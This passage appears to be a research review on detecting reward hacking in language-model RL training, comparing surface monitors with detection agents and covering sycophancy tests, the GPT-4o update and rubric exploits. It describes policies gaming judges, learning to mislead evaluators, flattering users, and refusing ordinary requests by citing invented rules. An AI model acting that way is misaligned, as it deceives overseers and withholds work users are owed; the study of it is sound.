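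After onset, the features usually spread fast. In the HealthBench lexical run, the share of answers with the phrase rose from 20% to 60% between steps 93 and 111. A developer taking readings every 50 steps could miss the whole rise. Format was the exception and took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. This may be because the format is harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the three-part structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

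The policy didn't learn to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, even though the judge rewarded these features throughout both runs. The researchers suggest that the features were too rare in the policy's normal answers for it to discover the bonus in time. Testing a judge for biases before training can therefore show which biases a policy might exploit, but not whether it will exploit them.

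### Reading the logs after the run

The researchers then tested whether a language model could find the onset from training logs alone. They gave this detection agent the prompts, answers, total scores and scoring criteria, but not the separate bias scores. It could read answers from any step, count words and phrases, write analysis scripts and keep track of its hypotheses. It typically compared early and late answers, chose a suspicious feature, measured how common that feature was at different steps and narrowed down where its frequency began to rise.

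It detected exploitation in all six runs. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, although the estimate for that run was still within the reference range.

The step-wise monitor used the same language model but had no tools. It read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed three of the six runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. Its results also varied widely across repeated trials, with a typical spread of around 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

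The most likely reason for the misses is that exploitation is hard to recognize in a single answer. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal. The problem becomes visible when someone compares checkpoints and finds that most answers now end that way. A surface monitor makes this comparison, which is a reason to expect it to do better than the step-wise monitor on these exploits if it counts the relevant phrase.

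The comparison isn't entirely fair to the step-wise monitor, which read 48 answers and used about 0.1 million tokens per run, while the agent used about 1.7 million. The agent still cost only about 5 cents per run, so expense is little reason to avoid it.

The agent's results have two other limits. It read complete logs after training, so it located the onset but gave no advance warning. The researchers also scored the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, where a detector that reported exploitation in every run would have missed nothing. They left out the two runs without exploitation, so the agent's false-alarm rate on clean runs is unknown.

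### Would a length counter have noticed?

The study did not test a length-only monitor or a simple count of markdown. The nearest evidence comes from general-purpose coding agents that read the same logs and gave a cause for each alarm. An agent running on Claude Haiku gave length as the cause in two runs. It put the onset at step 158 in the HealthBench self-praise run, 302 steps before the reference onset, and at step 150 in the VerInstruct lexical run, 34 steps after it. An agent running on Claude Opus gave markdown padding as the cause in the VerInstruct format run and put the onset 180 steps too early.

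The early alarms may be correct. The "clean" judge is also a language model, and its score is clean only in that it contains no injected bonus. If the policy had started exploiting a bias toward longer responses in that judge at step 158, the test would still have counted the alarm as a mistake. The researchers compared the clean judge with human scores at 24 steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good overall agreement, but it doesn't rule out a modest length bias.

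Most of the injected exploits would probably have changed standard surface measures very little. Adding a 20-token sentence of self-praise to a 600-token answer makes it about 3% longer, far below a 20% alarm threshold. A list of agreement markers might not include "feel free", since it is not a compliment, and a count of common openings would miss it because it comes at the end.

Yet all six exploits were surface features. The researchers defined onset using a script that matched text patterns, which worked because they had chosen the biases and knew what to look for. A developer in an ordinary run doesn't know in advance which biases to look for.

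A standard measure sometimes happens to fit the exploit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a self-improving system that exploited its judge by opening every explanation with a fixed preamble full of keywords the judge favored. Nobody had injected this bias, and the exploit resembles the lexical ones in CHERRL. But because the preamble hardly varied, a count of shared openings would probably have risen sharply.

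### Reading answers for style exploits

A language-model rater can look for style exploits without a phrase list. Four of the five models with complete results in *RH-Detect* were right 91% to 95% of the time on up to 2,261 examples of style exploits and clean answers, and the fifth, GPT-5 Nano, was right 66% of the time.

Exploitation is probably easier to detect in those examples than in a real training run. Many come from a dataset whose prompts state the flawed measure, such as grading a recommendation letter partly by its number of positive words. A detector given both the measure and a letter full of superlatives has a strong clue. Prompts in ordinary training don't describe the judge's weaknesses. The researchers also warn that exploited and clean answers may differ in style for unrelated reasons, and a detector could use those differences without recognizing exploitation. All six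 detectors they compared were language models, so the results don't show how well a word count would have worked on the same examples.

Training a detector for the task didn't reliably help. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth, holding out each source in turn. AUROC improved on five of the held-out sources but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the one with openly stated measures. Training a style detector on known exploits could therefore make it worse at finding new ones.

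### A null result for length

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, looked directly for a difference in length and found none. They trained models on mathematics and coding problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt. In the mathematics problems, the answer was disguised as a problem number. To identify exploitation, they replaced the hidden answer with a wrong one. If the model was right when the hidden answer was correct and wrong when it was false, it had been copying. They also studied multiple-choice logic questions, where a model could earn the reward by guessing.

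With both kinds of loophole, exploited and honest responses did not clearly differ in the number of characters, words or sentences. The exploitation was severe in the mathematics runs, where training with the hidden answers left the model with a true accuracy of 5.7%, compared with 48.4% after training on clean prompts.

Reading the text did not help much either. A language model that read the reasoning reached an F1 of about 0.4 on the logic questions and 0.1 on code. The researchers' own method, which examined how each response would change the model's weights, reached about 0.8 on both, but it needed someone to label a few examples. On mathematics, the text-based methods became useful only after the exploitation was obvious in the writing.

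This result applies most directly to tasks with an answer key. The reward depended only on the final answer, so there was little reason for exploitation to change the length of a response. An AI judge that favors long answers would give the model a reason to write longer ones. The comparison was also between exploited and honest responses, so it doesn't rule out drift in both kinds during training.

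## Do agreement and hedging markers reveal sycophancy and evasiveness?

A count of agreement markers measures how a model talks to users, but sycophancy depends on what it tells them. Suppose a user writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, isn't it?" Here are two invented replies:

| Reply | Agreement markers | Accepts the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question, and what a thoughtful thing to ask! The wall is too narrow to see from the Moon, though." | 2 | No |
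| "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon because it is more than 20,000 kilometers long." | 0 | Yes |

A phrase list would flag a correction that contains effusive praise but miss a falsehood stated plainly. The format edits that Akter and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, with 11.7% recall on sycophantic agreement.

Flattery and false agreement also seem to be separate inside the models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activations with and without each behavior, then added the difference back while the model answered. Adding the difference for false agreement could make the model agree with more false claims while barely changing how much it praised the user, and adding the difference for flattery could do the reverse. The main tests used arithmetic and simple facts, but they suggest that removing a model's compliments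 may leave its false agreement unchanged.

Training can still change both tone and sycophancy at once. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Training three of the models on cold, concise rewrites did little or no harm, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase in errors. However, the warm rewrites included validating language, so the models may have learned some deference directly from the examples.

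An increase in warm wording is therefore a good reason to test for sycophancy. Length would have been a poor guide here, because the warm models' answers were about 16% shorter.

### Testing the behavior

One way to test for sycophancy is to request feedback on the same text while varying the user's stated opinion of it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematics solutions. The user expressed no opinion in one version of the prompt, and claimed to like or dislike the text in others. GPT-4 then judged whether each comment was more positive than the one given when the user expressed no opinion. The sycophancy score is the percentage of more positive comments when the user liked the text minus the percentage when the user disliked it, so 80% and 25% would give a score of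 55 points. The assistants consistently shifted their feedback toward the user's opinion.

This test needs no answer key, because a poem's quality doesn't depend on whether the user likes it. It also doesn't detect constant flattery, so a model that praises everyone equally would have a high agreement rate and a sycophancy score near zero.

Sharma and colleagues also asked assistants about famous poems but named the wrong poet. The assistants could identify the real poets when asked, but they often used the wrong name when analyzing the poem. A reply can make this mistake without containing any agreement markers.

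Another test is to challenge a model's correct answers. The researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A script could count these admissions, but identifying the unwarranted ones requires the correct answers. It makes sense to challenge some wrong answers too, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

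The share of answers that change also depends on how firmly the model held them. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated firmness from the user's influence on multiple-choice questions. The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the user's suggestion, in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

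push ≥ gap

A suggestion with a push of 2 can overturn an answer with a lead of 1.5, but not one with a lead of 4. If training raises the lead from 1.5 to 4, the model will change its answer less often, even though it gives the user's claim just as much weight. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. A model that changes its answers less often may therefore seem more resistant to sycophancy when it has only become more confident.

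Post-trained models adopted a user's wrong answer more often when the user stated it after they had answered. When "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong option, came before the question, they switched to X on 12% to 52% of the questions they otherwise answered correctly. When the same sentence came after their answer, they switched on 61% to 100%. If the user objected without naming an alternative, models without post-training mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave up more of them. These were mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and models that reason first may behave differently.

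Yao and colleagues' results also show a weakness in measuring only drift. Among the Tülu-3 models, the supervised version gave in to objections most often, and DPO made this less frequent. A monitor that used the supervised model as its baseline would have reported an improvement, even though the final model still abandoned many correct answers. Developers need to measure the level of sycophancy as well as the change.

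### Comparing advice with human verdicts

Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against, but it can be compared with human judgments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Among responses that took a clear position, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average.

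The study used three sets of prompts. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second set was Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third set described actions involving deception, illegality or other harms, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

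The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. It is close to the simple average of 48, 51 and 47, and the human baseline for the Reddit posts was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them. On the general advice questions, a 48-point difference would put the models' endorsement rate at 87%, while a relative increase of 48% would put it at 58%.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a neutral tone made endorsement less harmful. They asked 804 people to imagine being in the wrong in a dispute, then showed them a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. Some replies were warm and humanlike, and others were neutral and machinelike. Endorsement increased people's ratings of how right they were by about 62% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by about 28%. Tone had no significant effect on either result, but it did change how endorsement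 affected participants' trust in the model's integrity.

This matters for surface monitoring because a phrase count would treat the neutral endorsements as harmless. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed conflicts from their own lives with a model. The effects were smaller but in the same direction, at 25% and 10%.

Users may not recognize sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticized earlier research for not evaluating how people perceive it. In the *Science* study, participants often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. They also rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, so training on user ratings could easily reward sycophancy.

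### Why preference data rewards agreement

Sharma and colleagues had already found this tendency in preference data in 2023. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. A regression on those labels predicted people's choices with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias was slight, as it was for length.

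The preference model used to train Claude 2, which learned from both human and AI judgments, favored persuasive sycophantic replies over brief corrections 95% of the time. It may have partly favored their detail, since the corrections contained no explanation. When the corrections did explain the error, the preference model usually favored them, but it still chose the sycophantic reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

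Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. A single measure of sycophancy can therefore hide changes in opposite directions.

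### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

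OpenAI released the update because offline results and user trials were good, even though some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and block launches over behavior problems, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testing and long-term user satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some models before release.

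OpenAI doesn't report a count of agreement phrases, so we can only infer whether one would have caught the problem. The count probably would have risen, because the company described the model as overly flattering and testers had noticed a change in tone. Running the same prompts through the old and new versions would have been an easy way to measure that change.

However, the count probably would not have stopped the launch. OpenAI had set out to improve the model's personality, so more friendly phrases could have looked like success. It had also heard concerns about tone and given more weight to the user trials. A test of how the model responds to opposite opinions or pushback would have been harder to dismiss because it measures behavior.

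A phrase count would also have missed some of the most worrying replies. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it could do all of this without praising anyone. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations requested by a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder. The quoted line encourages the behavior but contains no compliment or statement that the user is right.

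### Hedging can drift in either direction

More agreement markers are usually a bad sign, but either a rise or a fall in hedging can be harmful. Reward models tend to overrate vague answers, which encourages hedging, yet AI judges can strongly penalize explicit uncertainty, which discourages it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that adding expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers, without changing their content, cut its win rate against a weaker model from 58.6% to 22.8% when Llama-3-70B was the judge.

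Preference training can make a model express less uncertainty than it should. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors before DPO, but only 44.7% or 46.3% afterward, depending on the training data. Accuracy improved, so part of the drop may be because the remaining errors were harder to spot. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on a small Qwen model, using the same data for each. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well after supervised training, and less well after reinforcement learning or DPO.

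Preference training can increase confident errors only slightly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested a Mistral model on 22,267 questions before and after training on 3,000 preference pairs. Confident errors rose from 1,615 to 1,641 with ordinary DPO and to 1,687 with a variant called SimPO. The paper measured confidence by the model's internal probabilities, so a count of hedging words could miss the change.

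Optimization can also add hedging. *CoRe* (2026) describes a policy that learned to rewrite video-search queries by adding clauses about several things the user might have meant. The model that scored the results gave some credit for matching keywords, so these broader queries earned a higher reward. A search for words such as "perhaps" and "might" would probably have missed this hedging.

A hedge count depends heavily on the questions, as medical disclaimers show. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, but in 28% when the questions included images. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that medical disclaimers became less common between 2022 and 2025. Neither result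 isolates the effect of preference training.

Some disclaimers carry useful information. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), nearly all answers to highly urgent questions told the user to seek care. Other disclaimers seem uninformative. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful, so users could learn little from a disclaimer about whether to trust the answer. A grading rubric that rewards caveats could encourage models to add more of them.

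Models can also be evasive without hedging. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), policies trained on an AI judge's overall score for image captions made fewer false claims but left out more important facts. Their captions became much shorter, so length would have been a better warning than hedging. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives examples of a model that withheld educated guesses because this improved its reward.

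Disclaimers and refusals don't always change together either. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested ways to reduce unnecessary caution in Llama-3.3-70B. Telling the model that the user was authorized mainly removed disclaimers and had only a moderate effect on refusals, so a hedge count would have exaggerated the improvement.

### Comparing hedging with accuracy

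Hedging is useful if it is more common in answers that turn out to be wrong. To check this, a developer can count hedged answers separately for right and wrong responses to questions with known answers. Here is an invented example with 500 questions:

| Model | Right answers with a hedge | Wrong answers with a hedge | All answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60 of 300 (20%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
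| Checkpoint A | 108 of 300 (36%) | 72 of 200 (36%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |
| Checkpoint B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

At checkpoint A, the model hedges as often as before, but its hedges are no longer related to whether the answer is right. A simple count of hedges would miss this. At checkpoint B, the share of hedged answers has fallen by more than a fifth, but only because the model makes fewer mistakes. Its hedges still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as they did before, so an alarm set off by the drop would be false.

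The starting model in this comparison may not hedge well itself. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default, meaning the confidence they expressed didn't match how often they were right. People also disagree about how much doubt a word like "probably" conveys. A developer can partly avoid this problem by checking how often answers with each phrase are correct, but that requires questions with known answers, and the model may hedge differently when someone asks for advice about a divorce or a career.

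## Which exploits do surface-feature monitors miss?

Surface monitors miss exploits in three ways. An exploit may leave every tracked feature unchanged. It may change length or formatting in a way that doesn't show when quality peaked or what is wrong with the answers. Or it may change a countable feature that the developer doesn't track. Tracking more features helps only in the last case.

### Wrong answers that look right

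Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied exploits that fool people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The question-answering model's reward came from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how people checked programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

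Training made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. Evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points for answers and 14.3 points for programs. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 70.2% of the answers after training, up from 46.7% before. The same measure rose by 18.3 points for programs. With a second reward model, built from careful human judgments of this task, acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

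The question-answering model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence. As with invented citations, length and markdown are unlikely to reveal such evidence. The coding model wrote less readable programs with fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Wen and colleagues contrast these exploits with the long answers that Singhal and colleagues found, which people can recognize and reject.

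A more resource-intensive monitor, a probe that read a model's internal activations, also failed. It had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but it did no better than chance on the unplanned errors in this study.

These models were small and their evaluators were hurried, but surface checks also did little to catch the fluent wrong solutions in Wang's mathematics runs or the confident false claims in Akter and colleagues' tests. Someone has to check the content of such answers, with more time than the hurried evaluators had.

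### Length grows with weak and strong judges alike

Many developers try to make judging more reliable by breaking it into small checks. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a particular prompt, and an AI judge called a verifier decides whether the answer meets each one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, note that recent technical reports suggest the use of rubric-like criteria in production models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. A common formula for the reward is

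reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

A medical rubric might give 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor and 2 for not inventing a dosage. An answer that names the cause and invents no dosage, but never mentions a doctor, would score 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested what policies learn from such rewards. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical and science questions. In each domain, one run used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same rubrics but never supplied the reward. The weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria,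 and the strong verifier agreed on 92% in both domains.

Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the verifier had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel judges. Under the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest model. Under the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

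Quality also fell, so the rise in this share doesn't just reflect real improvements running out. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians, the weak-verifier policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The strong-verifier policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no sign of when to stop.

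The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups of similar size. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. These invented answers to it illustrate the three errors:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma increases more than red cells but never mentions dilution.
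- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy, and the verifier fills in the reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that blood volume rises in pregnancy, which is related but is not what the criterion requires.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also stayed stable throughout training. None of the errors is obvious from the text. An answer that omits half of what a criterion requires may even be shorter than a complete one.

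Responses nevertheless got longer in all four runs. The table compares that growth with the panel's rejections and with a separate quality rating. For the rating, an AI judge used a seven-point scale to score answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric.

| Domain and verifier | Final length relative to start | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality |
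|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 4.1 times | 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Science, weak | 2.4 times | 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Medicine, strong | 2.8 times | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| Science, strong | 1.6 times | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

A length monitor with a 20% threshold would have raised an alarm in every run. Responses grew most in the run that lost the most quality and least in the run that lost the least. But no growth threshold separates the weak-verifier runs from the strong-verifier runs, because responses grew more in medicine with the strong verifier than in science with the weak one. The researchers trained each combination of domain and verifier only once, and the four runs are too few to establish how reliable the pattern is.

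Length is also a poor guide to timing. For the medical run with the strong verifier, the paper gives the average length of answers to HealthBench prompts at each stage:

| Checkpoint | Average characters | Change from start | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,067 | – | 0.212 |
| Step 25 | 2,247 | +9% | 0.221 |
| Step 75 | 2,692 | +30% | 0.252 |
| Step 225 | 3,126 | +51% | 0.293 |
| Step 375 | 3,400 | +64% | 0.314 |
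| Last | 3,444 | +67% | 0.308 |

The alarm would have gone off by step 75, and stopping there would have meant missing about 60% of the eventual improvement on HealthBench. Length and score then leveled off at about the same time, which might suggest that a plateau in length marks the best checkpoint.

The weak-verifier run is a harder test of that idea, because its score peaked well before the end. The paper gives only the total growth in length for that run. If length grew steadily over the 475 steps, it passed the 20% threshold at about step 30 and was still growing when the score peaked at step 200. The alarm would have been justified, but it wouldn't have shown which checkpoint to keep. The self-internalization gap, a measure based on the policy's own probabilities, came much closer to locating the peak.

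### Better by the rubric, worse overall

A more accurate verifier can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the reference panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

Without the rubrics, the judges gave the trained policy a higher rating only for completeness, which rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on the seven-point scale. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

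The rubrics encouraged this trade. Criteria that required an answer to include something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors and unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria about content to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria about errors and unwanted content.

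Safety disclaimers improved the most of any category, with success rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. A hedge count that included phrases such as "consult a healthcare provider" would therefore probably have risen along with length. A developer who wanted thorough and cautious medical answers would have seen both increases as harmless.

The longer answers contained more factual claims, including more false ones. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the criteria for what an answer should include also tended to make more claims (r = 0.44) and more false claims (r = 0.20). Pooling easy and hard prompts hid this relation. But the share of claims that were false hardly varied with success on those criteria (r = −0.01), which suggests that false claims increased mainly because the answers made more claims overall. A length monitor would have detected the longer answers, but the developer would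 have had to check the claims to find the false ones.

The comparison without rubrics may overstate the damage. The judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one, which favors the original model. No people compared the answers. The decline was much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where answers grew by only two-thirds. The overall rating there fell by 0.24 points, and the judges preferred the original model on about 57% of the prompts with clear verdicts.

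The strong-verifier run improved by HealthBench's criteria but declined by overall comparison, and the length curve is compatible with both readings.

### Exploits that change something uncounted

Shan and Shao describe three ways a policy can exploit a rubric's wording. It can pad its answers, satisfy one criterion at the expense of another, or repeat the rubric's keywords without doing the work. Length is the natural measure of padding. The developer has to count refusals to catch a policy that refuses reasonable requests to score well on safety, and needs a phrase list to catch statements such as "I have ensured safety." To catch a retrieval system that copies its sources verbatim, the developer has to compare its answers with those sources.

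Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide a case where the exploit left unusual but countable traces. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combined three scores:

- Detail was the number of factual claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1.
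- Correctness was the share of those claims that the person's Wikipedia entry supported.
- Quality came from an AI judge.

A further term penalized very simple writing. In the version of the task that invited exploitation, detail counted double.

Averaged over ten runs, detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and quality fell from 0.47 to 0.39. Roughly, a typical paragraph went from four or five claims, one of them supported, to at least 14, with one or two supported. The check counted a claim as unsupported if the first 2,000 tokens of the Wikipedia entry didn't mention it, so some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

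The exploit depended on the weight given to detail. When all three scores counted equally, correctness rose to 0.49 and detail only to 0.37. The problem would not have been visible in the total score, which rose from 0.96 to 1.46 under the exploiting policy even with detail counted at its normal weight.

Length probably rose too, but the reward was meant to produce more detail, so longer outputs could easily have looked like success. Markdown density is little use for a single paragraph. Better clues were habits that let the policy fit in more claims, such as putting dates and institutions in parentheses and adding lists of invented examples after "e.g."

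The sentences also became very hard to read. The researchers measured this with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses words per sentence and syllables per word to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs. Grades of 25 to 30 or more were common. At 1.7 syllables per word, a grade of 28 implies sentences of about 60 words. Counting parentheses or words per sentence would have been as easy as computing any standard measure. But accurate dates would raise those counts as much as invented ones, so the developer would still have had to check the facts.

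A stronger judge can also miss an exploit that is obvious to a person. Liu and colleagues found an example in their study of reasoning judges, which used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Some of the smaller judges learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained with these judges also scored well with the gold judge, unlike policies trained with judges that didn't reason. Their gold scores rose slowly at first, then much faster from a point between steps 700 and 1,000.

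The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, citing an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It then added an assessment praising the refusal, formatted to look separate from the answer. In the published example, the user asked for an essay on good habits. The policy did not write one, but the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the answer full marks.

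The gold judge already had instructions to look for attempts to manipulate the score, and more specific warnings didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, where the policy won 89.6% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Policies based on two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so the trick may depend on the starting model.

Liu and colleagues do not report response length during training, so it isn't clear whether a length monitor would have been triggered. The benchmark's "style control" corrects for features such as length and markdown. Applying it raised this policy's creative writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%, so length and formatting don't explain the policy's success.

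A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned to add invented requirements that its own answer already met. The correction lowered that policy's score on difficult prompts from 97.2% to 86.2%, so style may have contributed, but most of the advantage remained.

Other simple counts would probably have risen. A policy that refuses nearly every request would have a high refusal count, and its shared-opening rate would also have risen if the refusals began with similar words. A person who read ten of the answers would have noticed that none of them did what the user asked. Counting refusals would have been a better safeguard here than the stronger AI judge, but only if the developer had thought to do it.

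## What happens when a monitored feature is penalized?

When a length monitor shows that answers are growing because the judge overrates long ones, the developer can subtract from the reward for each extra token. This often works on length, but it can make length less useful as a warning. Length was a useful warning because it tended to rise along with exploitation that the developer couldn't see. If the penalty keeps answers short, the length reading stays low whether or not the other exploitation continues.

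### A model with three features

Suppose training can change three things about a policy's answers: their length (L), their real quality (Q), and an exploit that nobody is tracking (E), such as invented citations. The judge's score changes by

2L + E + Q

so length earns twice as much as either of the others. The policy can't change without limit, so assume that L² + E² + Q² = 1. This is a crude stand-in for a fixed KL budget, since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change.

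The policy gets the highest score by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The weights are 2, 1 and 1, and dividing them by √6 makes their squares add up to 1, so the changes are 0.82, 0.41 and 0.41. A penalty of 2 per unit of length cancels the judge's reward for length and leaves weights of 0, 1 and 1. The table also includes one penalty that is too weak and one that is too strong.

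| Penalty on length | Change in length | Change in unseen exploit | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With exact cancellation, quality improves more than it did without the penalty, but the unseen exploit grows by the same amount while the length monitor reads zero. The weak penalty is also misleading, because the length reading falls from 0.82 to 0.58 while the exploit rises from 0.41 to 0.58.

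Whether the penalty helps users depends on how harmful the exploit is. Suppose one unit of the exploit does c times as much harm as one unit of quality does good, and extra length does no harm. The net benefit is then 0.41(1 − c) without the penalty and 0.71(1 − c) with a penalty that exactly cancels the reward for length, so the penalty helps if c is below 1 and hurts if c is above 1. If padding also annoys readers, so that each unit of length does as much harm as losing 0.2 units of quality, the same penalty helps until c reaches about 1.5.

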